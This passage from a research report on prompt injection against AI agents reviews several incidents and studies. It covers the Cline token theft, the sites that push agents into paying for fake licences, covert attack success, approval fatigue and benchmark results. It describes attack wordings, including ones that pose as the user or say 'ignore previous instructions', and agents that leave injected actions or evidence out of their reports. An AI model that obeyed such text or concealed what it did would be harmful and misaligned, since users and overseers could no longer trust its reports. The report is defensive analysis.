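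Khan reported the flaw on 1 January 2026 and published his findings on 9 February after several messages went unanswered. Cline removed the triage agent within 30 minutes and began replacing its publishing tokens, but it deleted the wrong token for npm, a public registry of JavaScript packages. On 17 February, someone used the token that was still active to publish version 2.3.0 of Cline's command-line tool. The release added an instruction to install OpenClaw but left the main program file unchanged.

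Cline published a clean version about eight hours later. StepSecurity counted roughly 4,000 downloads of the unauthorised one, and Microsoft saw a "small but noticeable uptick" in OpenClaw installations, according to *Cline CLI 2.3.0 Supply Chain Attack Installed OpenClaw on Developer Systems*. Downloads can include automated copies, so the number of affected developers may be smaller. Cline's extensions for code editors weren't affected. The Hacker News (2026) quotes Henrik Plate of Endor Labs, who considered the impact low because OpenClaw isn't malicious and the unauthorised release didn't start OpenClaw's background service.

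How the attacker obtained the token is less certain than some accounts suggest. *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent*, a security newsletter, states that the attacker used the triage agent. Khan found signs of cache tampering in release jobs between 31 January and 3 February, but says only that the triage agent was the most obvious way in. Snyk's *How “Clinejection” Turned an AI Bot into a Supply Chain Attack* (2026) says the flaw was exploited eight days after Khan's disclosure. By then Cline had removed the agent, and an anonymous sender had told Khan on 10 February that they had working credentials. The attacker probably stole the token earlier, kept it, and used it for the release on 17 February.

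Khan's test shows that the agent would run the added step. That step probably played a role in the real theft, but this is unproven. Under Cline's fixes, any future triage agent will have read-only access and no shell, release jobs no longer use the shared cache, and npm publishing no longer relies on long-lived tokens. None of these fixes depends on a model recognising the attack.

### Web pages that ask agents to pay

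By early July 2026, researchers had also found attackers using web pages to steer agents towards payments. Zscaler's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* describes a site disguised as documentation for a Python software library. Hidden text and machine-readable metadata said agents could fix a coding error only by buying a $3 developer licence. The page offered payment by card or cryptocurrency, then displayed a fake key. The site presented the payment as a routine part of the coding task, so an agent could pay and go on helping the user.

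The attempt was real, and its operator had ten GitHub repositories linking to similar sites and had filled the library page with keywords to make it rank highly in search results. The operator also used the page to try to sell the licence to human developers.

To see whether agents would comply, Zscaler built an agent with browsing and payment tools and ran it in a sandbox with no real money and no spending limit. Four of 26 models paid: Llama 3.3 70B, Llama 3.2 90B Vision, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Zscaler doesn't report how many times it ran each model or whether the agents also solved the coding problem. The test shows that the page can get some models to pay, but not how often deployed agents do.

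There is no public evidence that any agent paid the attacker outside sandbox tests. The attacker's cryptocurrency wallet had received payments, but they were larger than the page requested, and Zscaler suspects that they came from earlier attacks. OECD's *AI Agents Manipulated by Hidden Web Prompts to Make Fraudulent Payments* (2026), an AI-generated incident summary, reports that agents made unauthorised payments and that users lost money, but Zscaler's findings don't support either claim. *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026), a news report with the same title as Zscaler's post, correctly attributes the agents' payments to sandbox tests.

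The low price may have been deliberate. Amit Banker of Zscaler told SC Media that sums of $1 to $5 could avoid fraud alerts and stay within agents' typical spending limits. Such a limit is another approval given in advance, since it caps the loss from each payment without restricting who receives the money. If the user has asked only for help with code, a policy based on that request would exclude the payment tool.

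## What the user is told after an added subtask has run

When an injection replaces the office assistant's goal, the user may notice that a note or meeting is missing, but an added subtask can leave both intact. If emailing the contracts doesn't interfere with the other four steps, the assistant is equally likely to produce a correct comparison whether or not it sent the email, so a correct comparison is no evidence that the email wasn't sent.

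Few people notice a compromised agent without help. In *Are You Sure?* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026), 303 people did realistic tasks, such as choosing a job candidate, with agents the researchers had compromised. Only 8.6% perceived an attack, and 2.7% identified it correctly. In some of the nine scenarios, the agent gave a slanted result rather than taking an extra action, so the figures cover more than added subtasks.

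### Covert and overt successes

*Will the User Ever Know?* (Lee, Kim and Lee, 2026) measures how often an agent's final reply reveals the attack. In one run, a user asked a banking agent for their total spending in March. The agent also sent money to the attacker's account, but its reply included only the total, $1,050. In another run, with a different model, the agent changed the user's password and reported both the change and the same total in its reply. Both users got their answer, and the usual attack success rate counts the two runs alike. Lee and colleagues call the first a covert success and the second an overt one.

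For each run i, let sᵢ be 1 if the agent carried out the attacker's task and 0 otherwise. Let aᵢ be 1 if the final reply reveals that task or its effects, and 0 otherwise. Over n runs, the covert success rate (CSR) and overt success rate (OSR) are:

CSR = (1/n) Σ sᵢ(1 − aᵢ)

OSR = (1/n) Σ sᵢaᵢ

Every successful attack is one or the other, so the attack success rate (ASR) is their sum: ASR = CSR + OSR.

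Lee and colleagues ran four existing attacks on 949 pairs from AgentDojo, each made up of a user's task and an attacker's task. They took sᵢ from the benchmark's own checks. For aᵢ, GPT-4o read the user's request, the attacker's goal and the final reply, and judged whether the reply revealed the extra task. To check this judge, Claude Haiku 4.5 and two human annotators labelled 500 of the successful attacks. GPT-4o counted 198 as covert, Claude 214 and the humans 201. These totals are close, but disagreements about individual replies could cancel out.

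The two simplest attacks, a bare instruction and an order to ignore all earlier instructions, succeeded in at most 9.06% of runs. The table gives the results without defences for the other two attacks. One is disguised as an urgent message from the user. The other imitates the markers that separate speakers in a conversation, and Lee and colleagues didn't run it on Gemini.

| Attack | Agent's model | ASR | CSR | OSR | Covert share of successes |
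|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Posing as the user | Qwen3-235B | 37.62% | 29.72% | 7.90% | 79% |
| Posing as the user | Llama-3.3-70B | 22.02% | 11.80% | 10.22% | 54% |
| Posing as the user | GPT-4o-mini | 19.60% | 9.80% | 9.80% | 50% |
| Posing as the user | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 41.83% | 34.67% | 7.16% | 83% |
| Imitating speaker markers | Qwen3-235B | 17.07% | 8.22% | 8.85% | 48% |
| Imitating speaker markers | Llama-3.3-70B | 32.14% | 2.63% | 29.51% | 8% |
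| Imitating speaker markers | GPT-4o-mini | 17.49% | 1.48% | 16.01% | 8% |

Across the four attacks, the published rates work out to 997 covert successes out of 2,087, or 48%. Llama's replies disclosed 92% of successes for one attack and 46% for another, so a model's disclosure rate can vary with the attack. Lee and colleagues also built an attack designed to go unmentioned in the reply, and it had a higher covert rate than the existing attacks on all four models.

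Whether the user is told about the attacker's step seems to depend on what the agent does next. In 67.70% of covert cases the agent went back to the user's task, while in 70.92% of overt cases it went straight to its final reply. Lee and colleagues attribute this to a ReAct agent's tendency to describe its last action in its reply. There are many exceptions, but the tendency makes the user less likely to hear about an injected sub-goal, because the agent usually has more of the user's task to finish afterward. If the assistant emails the contracts before it looks up the budget, three ordinary steps separate the email from the reply.

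A covert success isn't always an added subtask, because the agent can leave the attacker's step out of its reply and also fail the user's task. On Gemini, the attack that posed as the user lowered completion of user tasks from 73.20% to 39.73%, and Lee and colleagues report completion separately from disclosure. Users also wouldn't always recognise an overt success. In one run, the agent praised a particular hotel, as the attacker wanted, before confirming the booking the user requested. This counted as overt because the praise was in the reply, but a traveller would probably take it for the agent's own advice.

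### Two assistants with the same attack success rate

Suppose two assistants each read 1,000 documents containing an attacker's text and carry out the attacker's step 200 times. Assistant A mentions the step in 160 of its replies and assistant B in 40.

| | Assistant A | Assistant B |
|---|---|---|
| Attack success rate | 20% | 20% |
| Overt success rate | 16% | 4% |
| Covert success rate | 4% | 16% |
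| Average number of successful attacks by the first disclosure | 1.25 | 5 |

The last row is 1 divided by the overt share of successes (0.8 for A and 0.2 for B), which assumes that disclosures are independent. A user who stops using the assistant at the first disclosure will have suffered an average of 1.25 successful attacks with A and 5 with B. The difference is smaller for a single theft, because even A's user finds out only after the contracts have been stolen.

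Real systems can differ in much the same way. The attack that imitated speaker markers succeeded 162 times on Qwen and 166 times on GPT-4o-mini, but 78 of the successes on Qwen were covert, compared with only 14 on GPT-4o-mini.

A company that relies on users to report attacks could also overestimate how well a defence works. On Gemini, Task Shield, which checks each tool call against the user's task, cut the success rate of the attack that poses as the user from 41.83% to 12.33%, a fall of 71%. Overt successes, the ones users could see, fell further, from 7.16% to 0.74%, or by 90%.

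### A record written by the software

Howard's assistants disclosed the hidden problem they had solved, but a user can't count on that. Even without an attacker, reports leave out most of what an agent did. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, compared agents' final reports with their logs in 5,851 real coding sessions. The median session had 59 actions, and the median report made four claims. On average, a report mentioned 9.4% of the actions. A useful summary has to omit routine file reads, but because omissions are normal, leaving out an email is no warning sign.

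Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich also found that the further an agent departed from its stated plan, the more its report resembled the plan rather than what the agent did. They compared only six broad types of action, such as reading and writing, so the result doesn't show which particular steps the reports left out. Still, a report that resembles the original plan would tend to omit an added subtask, because the plan never included it.

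Asking the model to include evidence helps only if it picks the right evidence. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) describes an agent that filtered the output of a code-checking tool down to one line giving the number of files checked and the time taken.

The software that runs the tool calls can keep a log without the model's help. For the office assistant, each entry would name the tool, the recipient and any attached files. The software should store the log where the agent can't edit it. It should also list whatever the agent sent, bought, deleted or shared separately from the files it only read, so that the contract email appears in a short list. The company couldn't recover the contracts with the log, but it could find out which ones were sent.

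### Confirmation before irreversible actions

Software can also ask the user before taking an action that nobody can undo, such as making a payment, deleting a file or emailing an outsider. These actions may be rare enough to ask about every time. In the coding sessions, 1,148 of 355,942 actions matched a pattern for irreversible commands, such as recursive deletions, which is about one in 310 actions, or one for every five sessions. An office assistant would have to ask more often because it routinely sends email.

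Many products ask for approval much more often and explain less. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), most approval prompts in deployed products show a raw command on a single line. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and files, and linked 31 to uninformative prompts and 80 to automatic approval. A prompt to run a setup script, for example, looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever code the script contains.

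Frequent prompts lead to approval fatigue, which Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes as gradually paying less attention to what one is approving. Users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most of those requests are probably harmless, so the high approval rate alone doesn't prove that users are careless.

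Anthropic's controlled test is more informative. Its research vendor had 1,053 paid testers work on a coding task and swapped one prompt in each session for a clearly dangerous command. Of these testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the decline compares different people. The testers also weren't risking their own projects. Anthropic published these results to justify replacing most prompts with an automated check, which blocked 89% of the same commands.

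Users did better in an independent study, *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026). The 113 participants, none of whom worked in software, supervised a simulated assistant through 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the assigned task. Those who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of the extra ones. Staying alert was probably easier than in a long coding session, because they read plain-language descriptions and made only 18 decisions, more than a third of which involved an extra action.

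In this group, 88% approved an extra call to the airport to confirm a flight, while no more than 35% approved any other extra action. The participants may have wanted the call, since Yan's study had no attacker and the researcher decided what counted as extra. But a bridging step is meant to look like this kind of helpful initiative.

Another group set rules in advance to allow, forbid or ask about four kinds of action, including spending money and sending information. They chose "ask" for 81% of the rules, then approved two-thirds of the extra actions they were asked about. Overall, they blocked only about 40% of the extra actions. Participants in all the groups nevertheless reported a high sense of control.

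A history of approvals is therefore a poor reason to stop asking for approval. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115. They likewise advise against treating repeated approvals as a stable preference, since they may reflect fatigue.

### Showing the plan and its changes

Users seem to examine plans more closely than single commands. Anthropic reports that they reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. This suggests that users read the plans, but it doesn't show that they would spot a step added by an attacker, because they may reject a plan when they want the work done differently.

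Approving the office assistant's plan at the start wouldn't be enough, because the fifth step appears only after the assistant opens the quote. The software would have to show the contract email beside the user's four original steps and mark it as new. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich recommend a similar display for finished work, showing which executed steps have no counterpart in the plan. But in their data, 87% of executed steps had none, partly because the plans were much shorter than the logs. Flagging all of these would bring back approval fatigue, so the display should probably highlight only new steps that send, spend or delete something. If an agent never writes a plan, the software would have to compare the executed steps with the user's request instead.

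### What would expose the contract email

The prompt "Allow the assistant to send an email?" gives the user almost no information on which to base a decision. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect of giving users more. In its main example, a user allows an agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. Injected text leads the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into the report, and the agent then asks for permission to send it to the auditor. The tool and the recipient are both permitted, and only the earlier copying reveals the problem.

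Eighty volunteers, 20 for each type of prompt, each judged six safe and six unsafe requests.

| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| The exact tool arguments as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| Arguments, the user's original restriction and a log in time order | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
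| The same facts, with the combined consequence stated and linked to its evidence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

Most of the improvement came from supplying the facts. The benefit of organising them is less certain. Comparing the last two rows, the adjusted difference was 7.9 percentage points fewer unsafe approvals, with a 95% interval from 19.7 points fewer to 3.8 points more. Even with the best prompt, people approved almost a quarter of the unsafe requests. Half of all requests in the test were unsafe, and people who meet an attack once a year would probably do worse.

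In the supplier example, the user would need to see four things before the email goes out:

- their own request, which asks for a comparison and a meeting and mentions no email
- the full address of the recipient, marked as outside the company
- the names of the attached contracts
- the source of the address, which is the supplier's quote.

The software can take the first three from the user's message and the tool call. The fourth is harder, because a model's account of why it made a call may be wrong. But the software can search for the address in everything the agent has read, and report that it appears only in the quote. The user could then phone a known contact at the supplier and ask whether the verification service exists.

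## How often agents carry out added subtasks in tests

Most prompt injection tests report an attack success rate that doesn't distinguish an added subtask from a replaced goal. Many also report how often the agent completed the user's task under attack, but they average the two results separately, so readers can't tell whether both tasks succeeded in the same runs.

### How AgentDojo scores a run

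Several of the studies above, including those on VeriGrey, Progent and covert attacks, used *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024). It has four simulated environments, each with user tasks, such as counting the day's appointments, and injection tasks, such as emailing a security code to the attacker. The first version paired every user task with every injection task in the same environment, so the office environment's 40 user tasks and six injection tasks made 240 of the 629 cases.

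Two small programs score each case. One reads the agent's answer and compares the environment's data before and after the run to decide whether the agent completed the user's task. The other checks whether the agent achieved the attacker's goal. In the supplier's quote example, the first would look for the meeting and its note, and the second for an email with contracts attached. Debenedetti and colleagues avoided using a language model as the judge because text that fools the agent might also fool the judge. Their method also works for agents that don't write down a plan, because it checks only results.

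They define three measures:

- *Benign utility* is the share of user tasks that the agent solves when nobody is attacking.
- *Utility under attack* is the share of cases in which the agent solves the user task "correctly, without any adversarial side effects".
- *Targeted attack success rate* is the share of cases in which the agent meets the attacker's goal.

In one set of tests from 2024, the main attack was a message telling the agent to do the attacker's task before the original one, so it added a task rather than replacing the user's. Attacks succeeded in fewer than 25% of cases against the best-performing agents, and most models solved 10 to 25 percentage points fewer user tasks under attack. Those models are now obsolete, but these measures are still in use.

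The phrase about side effects affects how testers score runs with added subtasks. Suppose the office assistant books the meeting and also emails the contracts. Under the literal definition, the email is an adversarial side effect, so the run doesn't count towards utility under attack. It counts only as a successful attack, just as it would if the assistant had abandoned the meeting. A tester who checks only for the meeting and the note would record a success for both the user and the attacker. A study that reports utility under attack therefore needs to specify which definition it uses.

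### Why two separate rates are not enough

Suppose a tester scores the user's task regardless of side effects. Let U be the share of runs in which the user's task succeeds, A the share in which the attacker's task succeeds, and J the share in which both do. U and A put limits on J but don't determine it:

max(0, U + A − 1) ≤ J ≤ min(U, A)

If U is 60% and A is 50%, then in 100 runs the user's task succeeds 60 times and the attacker's succeeds 50 times. That makes 110 successes in 100 runs, so both tasks must succeed in at least 10 runs. Both can succeed in at most 50 runs, because the attacker's task succeeds in only 50. The table shows the two extremes.

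| Outcome | Lowest overlap | Highest overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Both tasks succeed | 10 runs | 50 runs |
| Only the user's task succeeds | 50 runs | 10 runs |
| Only the attacker's task succeeds | 40 runs | 0 runs |
| Neither succeeds | 0 runs | 40 runs |

Depending on how often the agent completes both tasks in the same run, anywhere from 0 to 40 of the 50 successful attacks leave the user without the requested result. Reporting only the rates of 60% and 50% would not distinguish these cases.

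Published results can be just as ambiguous. Lee and colleagues report rates for Gemini 2.5 Flash of 39.73% for the user's tasks and 41.83% for the attacker's, so the rate at which it completed both could be anywhere from zero to 39.73%. Under AgentDojo's literal definition, no run can count toward both U and A, and added subtasks could make up any share of the successful attacks.

A test should report all four outcomes in the table. This would take no extra runs on AgentDojo, which already scores both tasks each time. Testers should also publish clean-run results so that readers can allow for ordinary failures. Recording whether the final reply disclosed the attacker's task, as the covert success rate does, would show how many users got the expected result without a warning.

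### Joint success in ToolHazard

Some published completion rates are high enough to prove that agents often completed both the user's task and the attacker's in the same run. In *ToolHazard*, Mou, Yang and colleagues (2026) used language models to generate 28 simulated environments and 87 user tasks averaging about 16 steps. Programs check the final state of each environment, and the paper reports separate completion rates for the user's tasks and the attacker's.

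The attacker's tasks used six wordings. One tells the agent to do the extra task first and then return to the user's. Another imitates a conversation in which the agent has put the user's task on hold. The last column below applies the lower limit from the previous section.

| Agent's model | Wording | User's task | Attacker's task | Minimum overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | Extra task first | 85.74% | 73.33% | 59.07% |
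| GPT-4.1 | Extra task first | 74.72% | 70.63% | 45.35% |
| GPT-5 | Extra task first | 80.59% | 51.49% | 32.08% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Extra task first | 80.69% | 23.06% | 3.75% |
| GPT-4.1 | User's task on hold | 41.30% | 58.00% | 0% |

If each run is scored only as a pass or a fail, the agent still completed the user's task in at least four in five of the successful attacks in the first row. But Mou and colleagues check several conditions for each task, so a run may receive partial credit. If so, the last column gives the minimum share of runs in which the agent made some progress on both tasks.

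The two GPT-4.1 rows show how much the attack's wording can matter. The agent completed 78.6% of user tasks without an attack. Asking for the extra task first barely lowered that figure, but claiming that the user's task was on hold nearly halved it. The first attack mostly added to the agent's work, while the second may often have replaced the user's goal.

A cruder wording, which orders the agent to ignore its previous instructions, succeeded only 1.18% of the time on GPT-5, GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V3.2. The more successful wording is also made to look as if it came from the user, which could account for much of the difference, so these results don't establish that agents accept additions and refuse replacements.

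Mou and colleagues' prompt for generating the attacker's tasks also forbids any semantic connection to the user's request, so a task can't be a sub-step or natural continuation of it. For the office assistant, creating an unrelated calendar event would be allowed, but sending contracts to verify the supplier's price probably wouldn't. ToolHazard therefore measures how readily agents take on tasks unrelated to the user's request.

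One of the six wordings presents the unrelated task as an unmet requirement for updating a record, so a test can exclude related tasks and still include false reasons for doing unrelated ones. This wording succeeded 63.20% of the time on Gemini 3.1 Pro, the highest rate of the six on that model, but only 30.41% of the time on GPT-4.1.

### Attacks that stay close to the user's task

An agent that refuses unrelated work may still accept a small, harmful change to the work it is doing. Gong, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On Task, Off Track*, tested this with NTBench, which compares three kinds of attack:

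- *Fixed targets* come from existing benchmarks and usually have little to do with the user's request.
- *Incorrect near targets* resemble a proper answer or action but contain an error.
- *Harmful near targets* also resemble proper behaviour, but include something harmful, such as disclosing private data.

In one banking case, a user wants to set up a recurring payment of 50. The fixed target is to change the user's password. The incorrect near target is to schedule the payment for the wrong day, and the harmful near target is to raise the amount to 51.

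To create the near targets, Gong and colleagues gave a language model the user's request, the relevant data and a correct outcome, and had it write an altered outcome and an instruction to produce it. For agent tasks, the correct outcome was the next step in the benchmark's solution. The team discarded unsuitable targets with automatic checks, and three experts audited a sample of the rest. The experts confirmed 98.0% of the sampled incorrect targets for agent tasks and 92.0% of the harmful ones.

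The tests covered ten datasets of language tasks, such as answering questions about a document, and two sets of agent tasks, AgentDojo and AgentDyn. AgentDyn has shopping, GitHub and daily-life tasks. Six of the seven models were commercial systems or recent open models, accessed through their developers' interfaces before 27 September 2026. The seventh, Meta-SecAlign-70B, is an open model trained specifically to resist prompt injection.

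In each case, every model faced the same three attacks of each kind. No attack adapted to the model or used a disguise such as a fake user message. In the language tasks, a system message marked the documents as untrusted. The agent tasks used the benchmarks' standard prompts with no additional defence. Gong and colleagues turned reasoning off or set it to low where the model allowed it.

The table shows the percentage of cases in which at least one of the three attacks succeeded. Each cell lists the percentages for fixed, incorrect and harmful targets, in that order.

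| Model | Language tasks | AgentDojo | AgentDyn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta-SecAlign-70B | 3.2 / 36.7 / 18.4 | 1.6 / 21.5 / 5.2 | 6.3 / 31.6 / 21.1 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.4 / 33.0 / 13.9 | 2.3 / 32.4 / 5.7 | 2.1 / 32.0 / 14.7 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 0.3 / 9.6 / 4.3 | 1.5 / 10.9 / 4.1 | 1.0 / 16.8 / 4.0 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.4 / 19.2 / 4.1 | 1.5 / 7.5 / 2.8 | 0.0 / 16.5 / 4.1 |
| GLM-5.3 | 0.9 / 35.7 / 12.7 | 4.4 / 27.6 / 12.8 | 0.0 / 41.0 / 17.2 |
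| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 15.5 / 51.3 / 32.8 | 5.9 / 32.2 / 8.3 | 1.0 / 43.4 / 10.4 |
| Kimi K3 | 1.1 / 36.2 / 14.5 | 1.5 / 16.4 / 8.3 | 0.0 / 35.3 / 11.8 |

Both kinds of near target succeeded more often than the fixed targets for every model in all three columns. The difference doesn't depend on having three attempts. With a single attempt on AgentDojo, the success rate for incorrect targets ranged from 3.4% on Claude Opus 5 to 16.4% on DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. GPT-5.6 Sol made an incorrect tool call in about a third of AgentDojo cases, though it looks almost immune when tested only with fixed targets.

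Scoring may explain part of the gap on agent tasks. A near target usually counts as met once the agent makes a tool call with the right key arguments, while a fixed target counts only if the attacker's intended result occurs in the environment, which may take several calls. But the gap was also large on language tasks, where a model judged all three kinds of attack. Human reviewers agreed with that judge on 91% to 93% of the records they checked.

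These results don't give a rate for sub-goal injection because they include attacks that corrupt the user's task without adding a step, such as changing a payment's date or amount. Some attacks do add a harmful step to otherwise correct work, but the published rates don't report them separately. They should, because an added step can also prevent the parent task from succeeding. In one GitHub case, the user wants to star a repository, but the attacker wants the agent to delete it first, which would make starring it impossible.

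NTBench also lets the attacker choose whichever goal the model is most likely to accept. An attacker who wants a company's contracts gains nothing if the assistant schedules a meeting on the wrong day. Gong and colleagues acknowledge that their results don't show whether a near target helps an attacker with a fixed goal. VeriGrey's bridging experiments address that question more directly, because they kept the attacker's goal the same while changing its link to the user's task.

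The verification request in the supplier's quote falls between the tasks in ToolHazard and those in NTBench. Sending contracts to a stranger is unrelated to the user's request, but the reason for sending them concerns the price the user wants to compare. A low rate of carrying out added subtasks on either benchmark would therefore be weak evidence that the assistant would refuse this request.

### What developers report

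Developers publish prompt-injection results in system cards, the safety reports that accompany new models. Anthropic's July 2026 card for Claude Opus 5 includes results from an indirect prompt injection benchmark developed with the security company Gray Swan and government institutes in Britain and the United States. TechFeed reports that the benchmark has 1,130 attacks across 28 scenarios in coding, tool use and graphical interface use. The attacks appear to come from a fixed collection, so an attacker with 15 attempts probably tries different attacks without adapting to earlier failures.

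Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) quotes results in which attacks on Opus 5 succeeded 0.2% of the time on one attempt and 2.0% within 15, compared with 0.5% and 5.5% for Opus 4.8. The rate within 15 attempts was 16.5% for Meta's Muse Spark, 20.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 20.8% for GPT-5.5.

These rates depend heavily on the number of attempts, and a rate for one number of attempts can't be reliably converted into a rate for another. If each attempt had the same independent chance p of success, the chance of at least one success in k attempts would be 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that single attempts against Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 4.7% of the time on an older Gray Swan benchmark. The formula would then predict about 99% for 100 attempts, but the measured rate was 63%.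 Presumably, attacks almost always fail in some scenarios and succeed within a few attempts in others.

Some developers also report success rates as a share of attacks instead of scenarios. Anthropic tested Opus 4.5 as a browser agent against an adaptive attacker with 100 attempts in each environment. It reported that 8.0% of all attacks succeeded against the model alone and 1.4% with improved safeguards. An environment where the attacker succeeds once in 100 attempts counts as only a 1% success rate in such an average, even though one theft may be enough for the attacker.

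Attack success rates also depend on the interface and the safeguards. In tests of Claude Opus 4.6 reported by VentureBeat, attacks in a restricted coding environment never succeeded in 200 attempts, even without safeguards. On a system with a graphical interface, the success rate without safeguards was 17.8% on the first attempt and 78.6% by the 200th. With safeguards, the rate by the 200th attempt was still 57.1%.

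The table lists more recent results.

| Model and test | Conditions | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5, Gray Swan benchmark in Anthropic's card | Within 15 attempts | 2.0% of attacks succeed |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, same benchmark | Within 15 attempts | 20.0% of attacks succeed |
| Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic's browser test | Per attempt, with reasoning on | 31.5% without safeguards, 0.5% with them |
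| Claude Opus 5, browser test in Anthropic's card | 129 scenarios | 0% of attacks succeed |
| GPT-6 Sol, OpenAI's test | Robustness score, where higher is better | 97.13% |

The Opus 4.8 figures come from VentureBeat's comparison of system cards, and the browser result for Opus 5 comes from The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. If the 129 scenarios were a random sample, zero successful attacks would be consistent with a true success rate of up to about 2.3%, at 95% confidence.

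*GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) reports that OpenAI published the score on 7 October. If the score is the share of attacks the model resisted, 2.87% succeeded. This can't be compared with Opus 5's 2.0% rate, because the companies used different tests and Anthropic allowed 15 attempts. OpenAI tested GPT-5.5 only against attacks it already knew, on connectors that link the model to other services.

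The first two rows of the table are comparable. In July 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) reported that the company's latest models had saturated common robustness tests, and introduced an automated attacker to find new weaknesses. GPT-5.6 Sol's 20.0% in Anthropic's card and its results on NTBench suggest that the model still had plenty of room to improve on some tests.

### What outside testers find

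Gray Swan runs a public comparison, the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, and keeps the test items private so that developers can't train on them. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that, within 15 attacks, attackers compromised Google's Gemini 4 Argon 2.3% of the time and Gemini 4 Carbon 2.5%, with Anthropic's models close behind. The rate for Nvidia's open model Nemotron 3.5 Super VL was 94.3%. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* gives 64.7% for Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro.

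These rates can be compared with one another, but probably not with those in Anthropic's card, even though Gray Swan helped create both tests and both allow 15 attempts. Opus 5's 2.0% would put it ahead of Gemini 4 Argon, yet the tracker reportedly ranks the Gemini models first. The two tests therefore seem to differ in their scenarios, attacks or settings.

Vendors' claims about their own tests need similar care. PromptArmor calls *FrontierBreach* the only known benchmark with a successful attack on Gemini 4 Carbon, which conflicts with the tracker's 2.5% figure.

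A low success rate for stored attacks is also weak evidence of how an agent will handle a determined attacker. *The safety number that was zero until someone tried* (Heaton, 2026) describes a commissioned test of Claude Code's auto mode in which no attack succeeded across 72 scenarios run ten times each. It contrasts this with a researcher's targeted attack, which worked roughly 60% to 80% of the time on a small sample.

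Public competitions test agents against many such attackers at once. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) analysed one organised by Gray Swan with government institutes and several developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. In *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know* (2026), Dziemian reports that 464 participants made more than 272,000 attacks on 13 models, and that all the models proved vulnerable. Participants had to make the agent act for them without the user noticing. This makes the competition closer to sub-goal injection than most benchmarks are, although a successful attack didn't necessarily leave the user's task finished.

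## Checking each step against what the user asked for

Even an agent that resists most injected text will accept some of it, so a developer may want a second program that compares each proposed tool call with the user's request and blocks or corrects any call that doesn't fit. The agent can still read anything and change its plan. For the office assistant, the program would have to decide whether emailing existing contracts to an outside address fits a request for a budget comparison and a review meeting.

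### Task Shield

In *The Task Shield*, Jia, Qin and colleagues (2024) propose checking whether a step serves the user's task instead of whether it is harmful. In one of their examples, a user asks for the preparation steps for spaghetti carbonara from a menu, and the menu's footer includes a command to add instructions and costs for every other dish. A filter for harmful content would not flag this command, but the extra work costs money and reveals information nobody requested.

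Task Shield processes every message in the conversation as follows:

1. A language model extracts all the instructions from the message, including implied and nested ones.
2. If the user wrote the message, the software adds these instructions to a set T of user tasks and stops there.
3. If the message came from the agent or a tool, the model scores each instruction e from 0 to 1 for its contribution to each user task t. Call this score c(e, t).
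4. The software adds up the scores, C(e) = Σ c(e, t) over all t in T. It labels e misaligned if C(e) is no higher than a threshold, which the main text of the paper sets at 0.
5. The software blocks misaligned tool calls and reminds the agent of the user's tasks so that it can try again. If the misaligned instruction is in a tool result, the agent still receives the result, with a warning attached.

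A step can score well without completing the request. If the user asks to book a meeting room, checking which rooms are free scores high. If the user asks to share a budget without saying where it is, searching recent files gets a medium score.

The table shows results on AgentDojo with GPT-4o, under the strongest of the three attacks that Jia and colleagues tried.

| Defence | Attack success | User tasks completed, no attack | User tasks completed under attack |
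|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.69% | 69.07% | 50.08% |
| Repeating the user's prompt | 27.82% | 84.54% | 67.25% |
| Tool filter | 6.84% | 72.16% | 56.28% |
| Task Shield | 2.07% | 73.20% | 69.79% |

Task Shield had the lowest attack success rate of the four and didn't reduce the number of clean tasks completed. That number rose by four out of 97, but with one run each, the gain could be chance.

Lee and colleagues' later test on Gemini 2.5 Flash was less favourable. About one attack in eight still succeeded, and 94% of the successful attacks were covert. Jia and colleagues had warned that they tested only one benchmark and one family of models, and that attackers might adapt to the model that does the scoring.

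The threshold is also easy to pass. If only a total of 0 counts as misaligned, the attacker's step needs to contribute just slightly to one of the user's tasks. Adding the scores makes this easier when the user has asked for several things, since a step that scores 0.05 on each of four tasks totals 0.2. In the supplier example, a scoring model that treats verification as necessary for the lower price will count the contract email as an intermediate step and let it through. Task Shield does, however, score each step separately, whereas one of *PlanFlip*'s checks averages the scores for a whole plan and can miss a single bad step.

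### AgentVisor

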